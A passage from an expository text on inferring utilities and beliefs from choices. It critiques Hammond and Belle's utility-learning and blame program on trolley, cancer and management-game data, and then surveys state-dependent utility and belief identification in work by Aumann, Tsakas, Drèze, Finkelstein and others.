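Next, the user decides whether the utility function should be context-free or context-relative. The program doesn't work this out from the data. The user also decides whether the utility of an outcome is a sum of separate weights, such as one for each person who survives.

Assuming proportional choice, the program then writes one equation for each decision in each context:

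Σ P(O | D, X) × U(O;X) = P(D | X)

The probabilities come from the first step, so only the utilities are unknown. There is usually no solution that satisfies every equation. The program therefore looks for utilities, none of them negative, that make the following total as small as possible:

Σ [expected utility of D in X − P(D | X)]² + λ × Σ U²

The first sum covers every decision in every context and measures how badly the equations fail. The second penalizes large utilities, weighted by a positive number λ. Finally, the program rescales the utilities to lie between 0 and 1. A user who prefers another choice rule can transform the choice probabilities before the fit.

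The penalty also sets an outcome's utility in a context to zero if the outcome never occurs there, because that utility appears in none of the equations. A user might easily take that zero to mean that people think the outcome is terrible, when nobody has had the chance to choose it. A context-relative function is likely to have more of these zeros because it needs a separate utility for each context.

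If the decisions themselves serve as outcomes, as the manoeuvres did in the pedestrian file, each equation has only one unknown, and the fitted utility is the choice probability divided by 1 + λ. The utility is then just a rescaled measure of how often people chose each decision.

Hammond and Belle describe their approach as similar to Nielsen and Jensen's 2004 method for learning utilities from behaviour that may be inconsistent. If a learner assumes that people maximise expected utility perfectly, and a doctor chooses surgery for one patient and radiotherapy for another in exactly the same context, the two treatments must have equal expected utility. After enough such reversals, the only function that fits is one that assigns every outcome the same utility. Proportional choice avoids this by allowing people's choices to vary, but it treats all the variation as information about utility.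 Hammond and Belle acknowledge that people are fallible, and mention the smoker who wants to quit and can't. Their program cannot recognise such a person, and would infer that he values smoking highly.

### The trolley survey

In the usual version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. Hammond and Belle put one of six characters on the main track and a different one on the side track. The characters were one person, five people, 100 people, the participant's pet, her best friend and her family, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 contexts. In each context, participants chose one of four actions:

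| Action | Main track survives | Side track survives | Participant survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Flip the switch | probability 0.6 | probability 0.4 | yes |
| Push the side-track character in front of the trolley | probability 0.8 | probability 0.2 | yes |
| Jump in front of the trolley | yes | yes | no |

Hammond and Belle explained the probabilities to participants in advance and collected 360 answers. They chose a context-free function, with one weight for each character and one for the participant's own life, because they didn't expect the value someone places on a character's life to depend on which track the character is on. That seems right, since the track affects who is likely to die, and the probabilities already account for this.

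The most likely action according to the program's probability model matched the majority's choice in all 30 contexts. This tests only the first step, because the program makes these predictions before it has learned any utilities.

The utilities are harder to check, since the survey had no question about how much participants valued each life. Hammond and Belle compared the learned weights with how often each character survived and found a close match. They admit that the comparison favours their program, because it learned the weights from data that included the survival rates.

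A simpler survey shows how serious this is. Suppose participants can only do nothing or flip a switch that always works, so they are choosing which of two characters to save. The participants survive either way, so we can leave out their own lives. Each context in which a character appears gives an equation that sets the character's weight equal to how often participants saved it there. Without the penalty, the best-fitting weight is the average of these frequencies, which is the character's survival rate. The weights would match the survival rates even if everyone had answered at random.

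The weights could still be a poor guide to what participants value. Suppose that a stranger is worth 1 to participants, their best friend 4 and their family 16, and that they choose in exact proportion to these values. They save the friend rather than the stranger 80% of the time, the family rather than the friend 80% of the time, and the family rather than the stranger 94% of the time. The fitted weights are 0.13, 0.50 and 0.87. The order is correct, but the family counts for about seven times as much as the stranger instead of 16 times. The answers contained the right ratio, since 94% to 6% is about 16 to 1, but the fit lost it by averaging across comparisons. In the real survey, with four actions and an unreliable switch, the weights need not match the survival rates exactly, but the match is still only weak evidence that the weights are right.

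The utility function also leaves out people's reluctance to push someone, because it depends only on who survives. Hammond and Belle gave pushing a better chance of success than flipping the switch because people are more averse to pushing. If the character on the main track has the greater weight, pushing has a higher expected utility than flipping the switch, which beats doing nothing. If the character on the side track has the greater weight, the order is reversed. Flipping the switch is always in the middle, so no choice of weights can make it the most popular of the three. Making the weights context-relative wouldn't help, because pushing and flipping lead to the same possible outcomes in any given context. The user would have to add "the participant pushed somebody" to the description of the outcome.

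### Blame on the tracks

Hammond and Belle checked whether the program assigned no blame when none was due, and whether it assigned more blame in the cases where they expected it to. They note that a proper test would need an extensive survey of people's opinions about blame, which they did not have.

With five people on the main track and one on the side track, someone who flips the switch deserves no blame for the death of the five compared with doing nothing, which would have killed them for certain. The program correctly gave this comparison a score of 0. Its overall score was 0.307, because jumping in front of the trolley would have been more likely to save the five. For this case, N was set to 0.762, 1.1 times the largest expected utility.

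They then put 100 people on the main track and supposed that the participant can't tell whether the group on the side track is five strangers or her own family. They set N to 1 and raised the chance that it is her family:

| | 0.3 chance of family | 0.6 chance of family |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the family's death if she flips the switch | 0.264 | 0.554 |
| Blame for the 100 deaths if she does nothing | 0.153 | 0.110 |

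Both rows change in the direction Hammond and Belle expected. The first score roughly doubles with the chance that her family is there, and the second falls because she now loses more by diverting the trolley.

However, the scores for flipping the switch are too high for the survey as described. If the switch works with probability 0.6, flipping it adds only 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the chance that her family dies in the first case, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the second. Cost can only lower blame, so these are upper limits on the scores. The program most likely used a success rate it had estimated from the answers. Each context had only 12 answers on average, spread over four actions, so a few lucky or unlucky flips could have moved the estimate far from 0.6.

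The scores for doing nothing look too low. Jumping in front of the trolley would have saved the 100 people for certain, so δ is 1. The extra cost of jumping is at most the weight on the participant's own life. If the utilities were the same as in the earlier case, that weight is at most 0.762 / 1.1 = 0.69, because she survives if she does nothing and the expected utility then includes her life. The blame for doing nothing should therefore be at least 0.31.

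The blame scores also depend on the unit of utility, because multiplying every utility by the same number changes the scores unless the user also multiplies N by that number. If N is 1.1 times the largest expected utility, even adding a constant to every utility changes the scores, because N goes up while the differences between costs stay the same.

### Simulated cancer patients

For the second experiment, Hammond and Belle generated records of 100,000 lung cancer patients from a published model of the decisions involved. The usual treatment is an operation to open the chest. If the cancer has spread to the middle of the chest, surgery doesn't prolong life more than radiotherapy, which carries less risk. The simulated doctors decide whether to order a CT scan, and then whether to perform a mediastinoscopy, a minor operation to look for such a spread. At each step, they follow the recommended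 strategy with high probability.

Utility here stands for life expectancy. The program gave its maximum utility, 1.000, to a successful operation on a patient whose cancer had not spread. Outcomes in which the patient died averaged 0.134. Hammond and Belle do not say which kind of function they used, but they imply that it was context-relative by listing the spread of the cancer as part of the context and reporting the value of surgery for patients whose cancer had not spread.

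They expected the learned utilities to be in the right order but not necessarily of the right size, because the simulated doctors try to choose the best option rather than choosing in proportion to expected utility. For example, if the doctors have two options and take the recommended one 90% of the time, the fit will tend to make its expected utility nine times that of the other, whether it adds a month to the patient's life or ten years. The average of 0.134 for deaths also shows that the sizes are wrong, since a dead patient has no life expectancy in any context.

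In 2018, Hammond and Belle wrote that assuming a linear link between expected utility and choice did not really restrict their work. By 2021, they had concluded that the sizes of the utilities depend greatly on the choice rule, and that the right rule varies by domain.

The program's choice rule also treats the doctor as if she knows whether the cancer has spread when she decides whether to order a scan, because it links her decision to its expected utility in the actual context. She doesn't know, so she must order scans equally often in both contexts. The program would then infer that ordering a scan has the same expected utility in both, even though a scan may lead to quite different results for a patient whose cancer has spread and one whose cancer hasn't.

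The blame scores were small. For a patient whose cancer has not spread, a false positive leads to the wrong treatment, and CT scans produce more false positives than mediastinoscopies. If the doctor used only one test, the program gave a blame score of 0.013 for choosing the scan and 0.000 for choosing the mediastinoscopy.

### The management game

The third experiment used existing data from a game in which more than 1,000 people assigned tasks to virtual workers. The game had six levels, which served as the contexts. After each level, players received ratings from 1 to 5 for the quality and timeliness of the work and reported how happy they were with the result. They also ticked boxes to show which strategies they had used, such as sharing the work out evenly or giving it to the most skilled workers. There were five boxes, so 32 combinations were possible.

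Only this experiment had both real people and a separate measure of utility, so it was the best test of the choice rule. If the rule were right, players would use a strategy more often when it made them happier. For each level, Hammond and Belle plotted how often players used a strategy against how happy it made them, and found no obvious sign of this. They suggest that players may not have played enough rounds to find out what worked, may have misreported their strategies, or may have had little influence on the result. They still regard the rule as plausible and say the evidence isn't enough to refute it. That is fair, but the experiment doesn't support the rule either.

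Hammond and Belle then had the program learn an explicitly context-relative function, with a weight for each rating in each level, and averaged the weights over the levels. Better ratings should have had higher weights. They did for timeliness, but the top rating for quality had only the third-highest weight. The weights were almost identical to the frequencies of the ratings in the data, which Hammond and Belle took as a further sign that the reported strategies made little difference to the result.

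The fit would produce this pattern by itself if strategies made no difference at all. Suppose that players get a low rating 30% of the time and a high rating 70% of the time whatever they do, and that they use two strategies equally often. Both strategies give the same equation:

0.3 × U(low) + 0.7 × U(high) = 0.5

Many pairs of utilities satisfy it. Both could be 0.5, or a low rating could be worth 1.67 and a high one 0. With a very small λ, the program picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.26 for a low rating and 0.60 for a high one. These utilities are in the ratio 3 to 7, the same as the frequencies, and a larger λ would shrink both without changing the ratio. The pattern therefore supports Hammond and Belle's explanation, but it also means the weights contain almost no information about what the players wanted.

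### The same total in every context

The remaining problem affects all uses of the program. In any context, the probabilities of the possible decisions add up to 1. If the fit is exact, the expected utility of each decision equals its probability, so the expected utilities add up to 1 as well:

Σ EU(D | X) = Σ P(D | X) = 1

Every context therefore has the same total utility, however much is at stake. The assumption that people choose in proportion to expected utility doesn't require this, because multiplying all the utilities in a context by the same positive number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The fit sets this number so that the total is 1. Changing the choice rule doesn't remove the problem. With the exponential-minus-1 rule and two decisions, the total always lies between 0.69 and 0.81 and depends only on how evenly people were divided.

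The effect on blame can be large for a context-relative function. The driver in the earlier example keeps course as he passes a parked van, when there is a 5% chance that a pedestrian will step out from behind it. If keeping course has a 0.9 probability of hitting a pedestrian who steps out, and evading always avoids her, then keeping course raises the chance of a collision by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

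The program would learn the same utilities from the pedestrian file as the engineer did, provided the penalty is negligible. These utilities already lie between 0 and 1. Evading would have lowered the driver's utility by 0.765 − 0.235 = 0.53, so with N = 1 his blame is 0.045 × (1 − 0.53) = 0.021.

If 20 times as much is at stake when she steps out, swerving has the higher expected utility. The driver then has no excuse, and his blame is 0.045 whatever N is. The file fits both cases equally well, but the program more than halves his blame because it assumes that hitting someone and swerving unnecessarily involve equal stakes.

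With a context-free function, all contexts share a unit, but the requirement of equal totals distorts the weights instead. In the trolley survey, let m be the weight of the character on the main track, s the weight of the one on the side track and y the weight of the participant's own life. Adding up the expected utilities of the four actions gives

2.4m + 2.6s + 3y = 1

The survey also included the context in which the two characters had swapped places, for which

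2.6m + 2.4s + 3y = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that m = s. An exact fit would therefore give all six characters the same weight, from the pet to the crowd of 100, and doing nothing, flipping the switch and pushing would be equally popular in all 30 contexts. Any differences between the learned weights exist only because the fit is inexact, and requiring equal totals pulls the weights closer together than the participants' choices justify.

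A better fit would compare actions only within each context. In the simpler survey with three characters, this would have recovered the weights of 1, 4 and 16. Learning a context-relative function would also require data on choices made under uncertainty, like that of the driver passing the van. Hammond and Belle could have collected such data with their own example of the unidentified group on the side track, by telling participants the chance that the group was their family and asking what they would do.

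## Money when someone falls ill

In a hypothetical trolley experiment, the experimenter can tell participants the probability that a particular group is on the track. Outside the laboratory, people form their own beliefs about what will happen, and others can't observe those beliefs. To learn from people's choices how much they value an outcome in two different contexts, researchers therefore have to infer their beliefs at the same time.

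The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), which describes a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. He can choose a bet that pays $100 if she survives or one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. Even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died. On Savage's theory, this preference would imply that he thinks she will probably live.

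In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) quotes Savage's reply. Savage agreed that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also defended the idea that the same consequence could occur in every state, saying he could imagine the wife dying in the medical sense and still being restored to her husband in good health. A husband who could imagine this too could value the $100 separately from her survival, but few husbands could, and it would be hard to tell whether one had succeeded.

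### What a bet reveals

Suppose that an extra dollar is worth 1 to the man if his wife lives and 0.2 if she dies, and that he gives her an even chance. The expected utilities of the two bets are

- on her survival: 0.5 × 100 × 1 = 50
- on the coin: 0.5 × (0.5 × 100 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 × 0.2) = 30

He would bet on her survival even if he gave her only a 20% chance, since that bet would then be worth 20 and the other 18.

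An experimenter could try to measure his belief by adjusting the bias of a coin until he no longer minds which bet he gets. If he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, this happens when the coin lands heads five times out of six, because 5/6 × 60 = 50. An experimenter who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to him whether or not she survived would conclude that he thought her chance of survival was 83%.

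More bets would not correct the mistake, for the same reason that no bet on the weather could distinguish the two walkers. His choices depend only on each state's probability multiplied by the value of a dollar in that state, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she lives and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if she dies. A stranger who thinks she has a five in six chance of living, and who values a dollar at 0.6 either way, has the same products and so would make the same choices.

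### The wife's insurance policy

Tsakas, an economist at Maastricht University, gives an example with the roles reversed. A man is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition. His wife privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurance company offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it.

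At that price she does not mind whether she buys the policy. If he recovers, she will have lost the $10,000 premium. If he doesn't, she will be $90,000 better off. Tsakas assumes that each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility within a state. If v stands for that amount, then

P(recovers) × v(recovers) × 10,000 = P(paralysed) × v(paralysed) × 90,000

An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same value in both states will conclude that recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis, which makes its probability 90%. But she thinks that paralysis is nine times as likely as recovery. Putting 0.1 and 0.9 into the equation gives

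v(recovers) / v(paralysed) = (0.9 × 90,000) / (0.1 × 10,000) = 81

Tsakas gets the same figure. A dollar has to be worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers, because the odds she appears to give are 9 to 1 in favour of recovery and her real odds are 9 to 1 against. Other combinations would explain the premium equally well:

| Her belief that he will recover | Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to its value if he doesn't |
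|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 25% | 27 |
| 10% | 81 |

The ratio of 81 illustrates the problem vividly, but it is hard to believe. Tsakas explains it by saying that she will enjoy spending money more if her husband can share it, but a paralysed man may also need nursing and a converted house. If she put his chance of recovery at 95%, the same premium would mean that a dollar was worth about twice as much to her if he stayed paralysed.

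Paying her for an accurate forecast does not help either. Under a quadratic scoring rule, a common method in experiments, she reports a probability r that he will recover, and receives 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if he does and 100 × (1 − r²) dollars if he doesn't. Someone who cared only about the expected payment would report her true belief. If the wife honestly reports 10%, she gets $19 if he recovers and $99 if he doesn't. Reporting 90% swaps the two payments. If a dollar is worth 81 units of utility to her when he recovers and 1 when he doesn't, reporting 10% has an expected utility of 0.1 × 81 × 19 + 0.9 × 99 = 243, and reporting 90% has 0.1 × 81 × 99 + 0.9 × 19 = 819. She therefore does better by reporting 90%, the same wrong answer that the insurance company would have inferred.

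The choice of row in the table matters when someone uses the wife's belief for anything besides predicting her choices among bets and policies, although some theorists have replied that it hardly matters because every row predicts the same choices. In an example from Tsakas, the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and the wife's belief is a good estimate of that chance. If the employer took her belief to be 90% when it was actually 50%, he would extend the contract by mistake. An observer who wants to learn the wife's utilities could instead set her belief too low. If he assumes that she shares her doctor's estimate of 10% when her own, more hopeful estimate is 50%, he will conclude that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers, when it is actually worth nine times as much.

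### A year later

Once the year is over, the wife knows whether her husband has recovered. If he has, any choice she makes between a new car and a holiday will show which she values more now that he is well. Like the drivers' choices in the pedestrian file, it won't show how she would trade off outcomes between contexts, because nobody can offer to take $10,000 from her in this world and give her $90,000 in the one where he stayed paralysed.

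The insurance policy reveals a trade-off, since the wife would give up money in one state to get money in the other. This gives the observer one equation with two unknowns, her belief and the relative value of a dollar in the two states. If he knew one, he could calculate the other. For example, if her husband's recovery depended on a public lottery with known odds, and she accepted those odds, the observer could calculate the relative value of a dollar from the premium.

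### Assuming that a dollar is always worth the same

Most experimenters who measure beliefs adopt Savage's assumption and treat money as equally valuable in every state. That is reasonable when people do not care which state occurs, as with the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. But researchers often ask about events people care about a great deal. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the example of Democrats and Republicans, who usually report very different chances that a given candidate will win. Their beliefs may differ that much, or they may exaggerate in favour of their own side even when paid for accuracy.

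As we saw with the two walkers, a person's choices can contradict this assumption but cannot confirm it. For example, suppose the wife's utility for q dollars is q² if her husband recovers and q if he stays paralysed. If he recovers, she would rather have a 50% chance of $100 than $60 for certain, because 0.5 × 100² = 5,000 is more than 60² = 3,600. If he stays paralysed, she would take the $60, so no single utility function for money fits both choices.

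Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, showed that the assumption can give different answers depending on which prize the observer treats as constant in value. A simplified version of their argument uses two currencies. Tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen, and a woman does not mind in which case she wins a dollar. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks they are equally likely. But she could change the dollar for 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference means that she thinks the first case is twice as likely as the second, with a probability of 2/3.

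Both calculations use the same choices, and each assumes that some prize has a constant value. An observer who assumes utility is state-independent therefore still has to decide what to measure it in. He may have good reasons to pick one currency, for example if the woman buys everything in dollars, but he can't get those reasons from her bets.

### Asking her to suppose a different chance

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind (1983) proposed adding hypothetical choices to the real ones. An observer asks the wife how she would choose if the chance of recovery were a given number. Because the observer sets the probability, he only has to work out the relative value of a dollar.

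For example, he could ask her how much she would pay for the same policy if the chance were 50%. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when her husband recovers, she would pay at most $100,000 / 82, or about $1,220. He can calculate the 81 from her answer, then use the $10,000 she is actually willing to pay to infer that her belief is 10%.

This works only if she values money in the hypothetical case as she does in the real one and can put her own belief aside. Someone who has watched her husband lie paralysed for months may find that difficult. If she could imagine a chance of only 30%, she would offer $2,800. The observer, still calculating with 50%, would infer a ratio of about 35 and a belief of 21%, twice the real figure.

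Karni, Schmeidler and Vind ask a hypothetical question of the kind Savage allowed as a compromise. Tsakas objects that hypothetical choices are cumbersome to collect. A careless answer also carries no financial penalty, since nobody can set the husband's chance of recovery at a different level and see whether his wife pays.

Tsakas says that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane would let people compare lotteries in different states. An observer could ask the wife whether she would rather have $1,000 and a healthy husband or $50,000 and a paralysed one, but she would choose the healthy husband for his own sake. To learn how she values the money, the observer has to keep the chance of recovery the same on both sides. He could tell her that the chance is 50% and ask whether she would prefer an extra $1,000 if her husband recovers or an extra $50,000 if he doesn't. She would choose the $1,000 until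 the other sum reached $81,000. She would again have to assume a chance of recovery that she does not believe in.

Karni suggested in 1999 that experimenters could get ever closer to a person's real belief by raising the payments without limit, provided that the utility she gets from each state is bounded. As Tsakas notes, that requires either enormous costs or imaginary money. In the same year, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni considered people whose stake in the outcome consists of payments that the experimenter can't see. If the husband will go back to a well-paid job when he recovers, an extra dollar may be worth less to his wife simply because she will be richer. The experimenter has to find out how large these payments are before measuring her belief in the usual way. This doesn't help with the part of her stake that isn't financial.

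### Changing the chance

Jacques Drèze printed Aumann's letter as an appendix to his *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences* (1987). Drèze's theory uses choices by people who can influence which state occurs. The theory is general, but a simple case shows why such choices help.

Suppose the wife can arrange extra physiotherapy, which would cost her nothing and make her husband slightly more likely to recover. Normally she would arrange it. An observer asks her how large a payment, made only if her husband stayed paralysed, would make her stop caring whether he had the physiotherapy. Suppose she says $8.1 million. The observer then asks how large a fine, charged only if her husband recovered, would have the same effect, and she says $100,000.

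At either of those sums, the two states are equally good for her. The difference between having a healthy husband and a paralysed one is therefore worth 8.1 million dollars to her if he is paralysed and 100,000 dollars if he recovers, so a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The observer can work this out without knowing how likely she thinks recovery is or how much she thinks the physiotherapy helps. He can then infer her belief from the insurance premium.

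He has also learned how much she wants her husband to recover, which he could not learn from her decision about the insurance policy. Like the unknown constants in the drivers' utilities, the strength of that wish does not affect whether she buys the policy, but it does make her want physiotherapy more.

Getting this information requires a different set of assumptions. The calculation treats the eight millionth dollar as worth as much as the first, which is implausible, so a careful observer would have to measure how the value of money changes as the wife gets richer. She also has to believe that the physiotherapy works. A loving wife might refuse to name any sum. Tsakas points out that the approach is no use when the facts are already settled, such as whether her husband has a particular gene.

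In Tsakas's 2021 paper, the experimenter influences the state instead, and learns only whether someone's reported belief is too high or too low. A Democrat first reports the chance that the Democratic candidate will win, and a scoring rule determines her chance of winning a fixed prize. She then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her the prize and the campaign a donation, and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives her the prize and tails gives the campaign the donation.

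Both tosses give her an even chance of the prize and the campaign an even chance of the donation. But in the first she gets the prize exactly when the donation has made a Democratic victory more likely. She will choose it if the prize is worth more to her after a victory than after a defeat. In that case, she also had a reason to overstate the chance of victory when she reported it. If the prize is worth 3 to her after a victory and 1 after a defeat, and the donation raises the chance of victory by two percentage points, the first toss is better by

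0.5 × 0.02 × (3 − 1) = 0.02

If she thought the donation would raise the chance by ten points, the difference would be larger but she would make the same choice. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know how effective she thinks donations are, as long as she thinks they help. If she doesn't mind which toss she gets, her report was accurate. If she prefers one, the experimenter learns the direction of the error but not its size. With a difference of only 0.02, someone who didn't think carefully could easily choose the wrong toss.

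### The drug trial

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) returns to measuring the belief itself, using a second uncertain fact that he calls a proxy. The husband takes part in a trial of a promising new drug. His wife knows he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo, but she doesn't know which he got.

The experimenter asks her how likely it is that her husband had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. She answers 80% and 40%. The experimenter can pay her for the first answer with a bet that counts only if her husband recovers. A dollar then has the same value to her whether she wins or loses the bet, so she has no reason to misstate her belief. The experimenter can pay her for the second answer in the same way, with a bet that counts only if he stays paralysed.

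Her two answers have to average out to the 50% that she was told. If x is her belief that he will recover now that he is in the trial, then

0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

so x is 0.25. Multiplying her probabilities together gives her belief about each combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If he had the placebo, his chance of recovery is 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%. A placebo should make no difference, so she would also have put his chance at 10% without the trial. The insurance premium then gives the ratio of 81.

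Tsakas compares his method to instrumental variables in econometrics. When researchers can't defend an assumption about the variable they are interested in, they look for another variable for which they can defend a similar assumption. It is implausible that the wife doesn't care whether her husband recovers, but much easier to believe that, once she knows how he is, she doesn't care whether he had the drug.

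The method still needs four conditions. The wife must have no stake in the drug once she knows her husband's health, so it can't have side effects that matter to her. Some result, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. She must accept the 50%, and she must think the drug makes a difference. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can't verify the first three conditions, though they can sometimes show that one is false. Choices can test the last if the first is true.

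His story satisfies the second condition by supposing that the husband doesn't know he is in a trial, since otherwise his hopes might affect his recovery. A real trial would normally need his consent, so Tsakas offers alternatives and argues that some suitable proxy will nearly always be available. One is a gene linked to recovery that half of all men carry. In another, a doctor has predicted that the husband will recover, and the wife is told that this doctor has a 50% chance of being an expert and a 50% chance of being a charlatan whose predictions are worthless.

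The doctor is easier to arrange than a trial, but the 50% chance that he is an expert has to be her estimate *after* she has heard the prediction. Suppose that she takes it as the chance beforehand, that an expert is always right and that a charlatan predicts recovery half the time. She thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovery, so an expert would predict recovery only 10% of the time. A prediction of recovery is therefore evidence that the doctor is a charlatan, and it lowers the chance that he is an expert to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or one in six. She would put the probability that the doctor is an expert at 2/3 if her husband recovers and 0 if he doesn't. An experimenter who combined these answers with the original 50% would calculate that she had given her husband a 50% chance of recovery, when she had really given him 10%.

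Small errors matter too. If the wife in the drug trial had answered 75% instead of 80% to the first question, the method would have given a belief of 14% and a ratio of 54. People are rarely precise to within five percentage points on such questions, so the experimenter would need to repeat the measurement with different proxies and check whether the results agreed.

Jay Lu (2019) takes a related approach, in which the observer gives people different information and watches how often their choices change. Tsakas calls it very promising but notes that it may need a lot of data, because the observer has to estimate how often people make each choice under each kind of information.

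Even a perfect measurement of the wife's belief would leave part of her utility function undetermined. Tsakas's theorem allows a different constant to be added to her utility in each state, and we saw that these constants don't affect her choices among policies. The ratio of 81 concerns only the value of an extra dollar, so it doesn't show that she prefers her husband to recover, although Tsakas says in his 2022 paper that his approach shows this. A wife facing large bills for her husband's care could value a dollar more if he stayed paralysed and still want his recovery above all else. To learn whether she prefers his recovery, an observer would need a choice that affects whether he recovers, like the one about physiotherapy.

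### Asking people how happy they are

An observer can avoid relying on people's beliefs by waiting until they know their state of health and then asking how they feel. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, did this with data from the Health and Retirement Study, which is based on repeated interviews with elderly and near-elderly Americans. They combined people's reported wellbeing with their number of chronic diseases and permanent income, a measure of how well off they are over the long run.

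The method compares how much difference money makes to people's wellbeing before and after they fall ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy people report an average wellbeing of 80 if they are rich and 70 if they are poor. After they fall ill, the averages drop to 68 and 60. The gap has narrowed from 10 to 8, so the extra money makes 20% less difference when people are ill. Illness makes both groups less happy, but only the change in the gap shows how the value of money depends on health.

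Finkelstein and colleagues found that money becomes less valuable when someone falls ill. When the number of chronic diseases was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much that number typically varies from person to person), extra consumption was less valuable than for someone with none. Point estimates of the decline ranged from 10% to 25%. In an earlier version of the study, they reported a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 17% for the decline. The top of the later range lies outside that interval, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

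People who have lived with an illness for years may get used to it and call a day good that they would once have called mediocre. If this raises all ill people's answers by five points, it does no harm, because the averages in the example become 73 and 65 and the gap is still 8. But the results would be misleading if ill people used a narrower part of the scale. Suppose that money makes just as much difference to them as before, but they now report a difference of 8 points where they would once have reported 10. The researcher would again see a gap of 8 and would mistakenly conclude that money had lost 20% of its value.

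In symbols, the reported wellbeing is

reported = a(X) + b(X) × actual wellbeing

where X is the person's health. Comparing rich and poor removes a(X) but leaves b(X), which is the same kind of unknown factor that kept the engineer from comparing the stakes in two traffic situations. To estimate it, researchers could ask healthy and ill people to rate the same descriptions of other people's lives. If the ill consistently rated two lives closer together, the researchers could correct for the difference, provided that both groups understood the descriptions in the same way.

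Rich and poor people may also differ in ways other than their spending. If richer patients get better treatment, they will suffer less from the same disease. That would keep the gap wide and hide part of any decline in the value of money.

These estimates are far from 81. If a dollar is worth 10% to 25% less to a woman when she is ill, an observer who ignores the difference will misjudge her beliefs only modestly. If she thought she had an even chance of staying healthy, she would bet as if the chance were between 53% and 57%. The comparison is loose, because the study measured the effect of people's own chronic diseases, while Tsakas's example concerns a husband's paralysis. Still, it suggests that confusing beliefs with values may often cause only a small error for ordinary changes in health.

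It can matter more for insurance. Suppose that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already spends, and that insurance is sold at fair odds. If the value of money didn't depend on health, she would buy enough cover to spend the same amount on ordinary things whether sick or well. If money is worth 10% to 25% less to her when she is ill, she should buy less cover, so that she spends 10% to 25% less on those things when ill. Finkelstein and colleagues' calculations also suggest that the effect can substantially change the best level of health insurance benefits and lifetime saving.

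Later research has supported both directions. *Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance* (Blundell, Borella and colleagues, 2024) studies American households over 65, whose consumption falls after a temporary decline in health. It attributes most of the fall to a drop in the value of consumption, which agrees with the result from reported wellbeing. The paper infers this from spending, so the finding depends on whether its model of how households plan is right, not on how ill people use a happiness scale.

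Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, found that many older Americans hold on to their wealth because they strongly value being able to pay for care if they can no longer look after themselves. In their study, money is therefore worth more in bad health. They relied partly on hypothetical questions, much as Karni, Schmeidler and Vind had suggested.

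The two findings are compatible if illness makes holidays and restaurant meals less enjoyable but creates a need for nursing. The value of a dollar can then rise or fall, depending on the illness, how much care the person's insurance already covers, and whether the researcher counts spending on care with other spending.

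## Writing the situation into the outcome

Finkelstein and colleagues treated health as a context that changes what money is worth. They could instead have treated a holiday in good health and a holiday in bad health as two outcomes with one utility each. The same device would split the driver's swerve in two, depending on whether anybody was in the road. Redescription of this kind is always possible. Given any context-relative function, a researcher can call each combination of an outcome and a context a new outcome and copy the number across:

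U(O-in-X) = U(O;X)

The new function does not depend on context and predicts exactly the same choices. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether this solves anything, mostly over small puzzles in which a sensible person seems to break the rules of expected utility.

### A mother with one treat

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces the example to work by Diamond in 1967.

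Suppose that "my daughter gets it" and "my son gets it" are both worth 10 to her. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so she should not care whether she tosses. The same is true for any two equal values, because their average is that same value. Her preference violates the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, should not change how they compare. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* finds that five leading economic theories of fairness, which depend only on who ends up with what, do not capture her concern when economists extend them to lotteries in the usual way.

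An observer can restore consistency by including the procedure in the outcome. If a child getting the treat by a toss is worth 11, and getting it because the mother chose is worth 10, the toss has an expected utility of 11 and the mother is right to prefer it.

The new description also explains why the mother stops after one toss. If the daughter wins, giving her the treat completes a fair toss, and tossing again would cheat her. If only the recipient mattered, the mother would be back where she started and would rather toss again than hand over the treat. The observer needs another, lower number for a treat that a child gets only because her mother ignored the first result.

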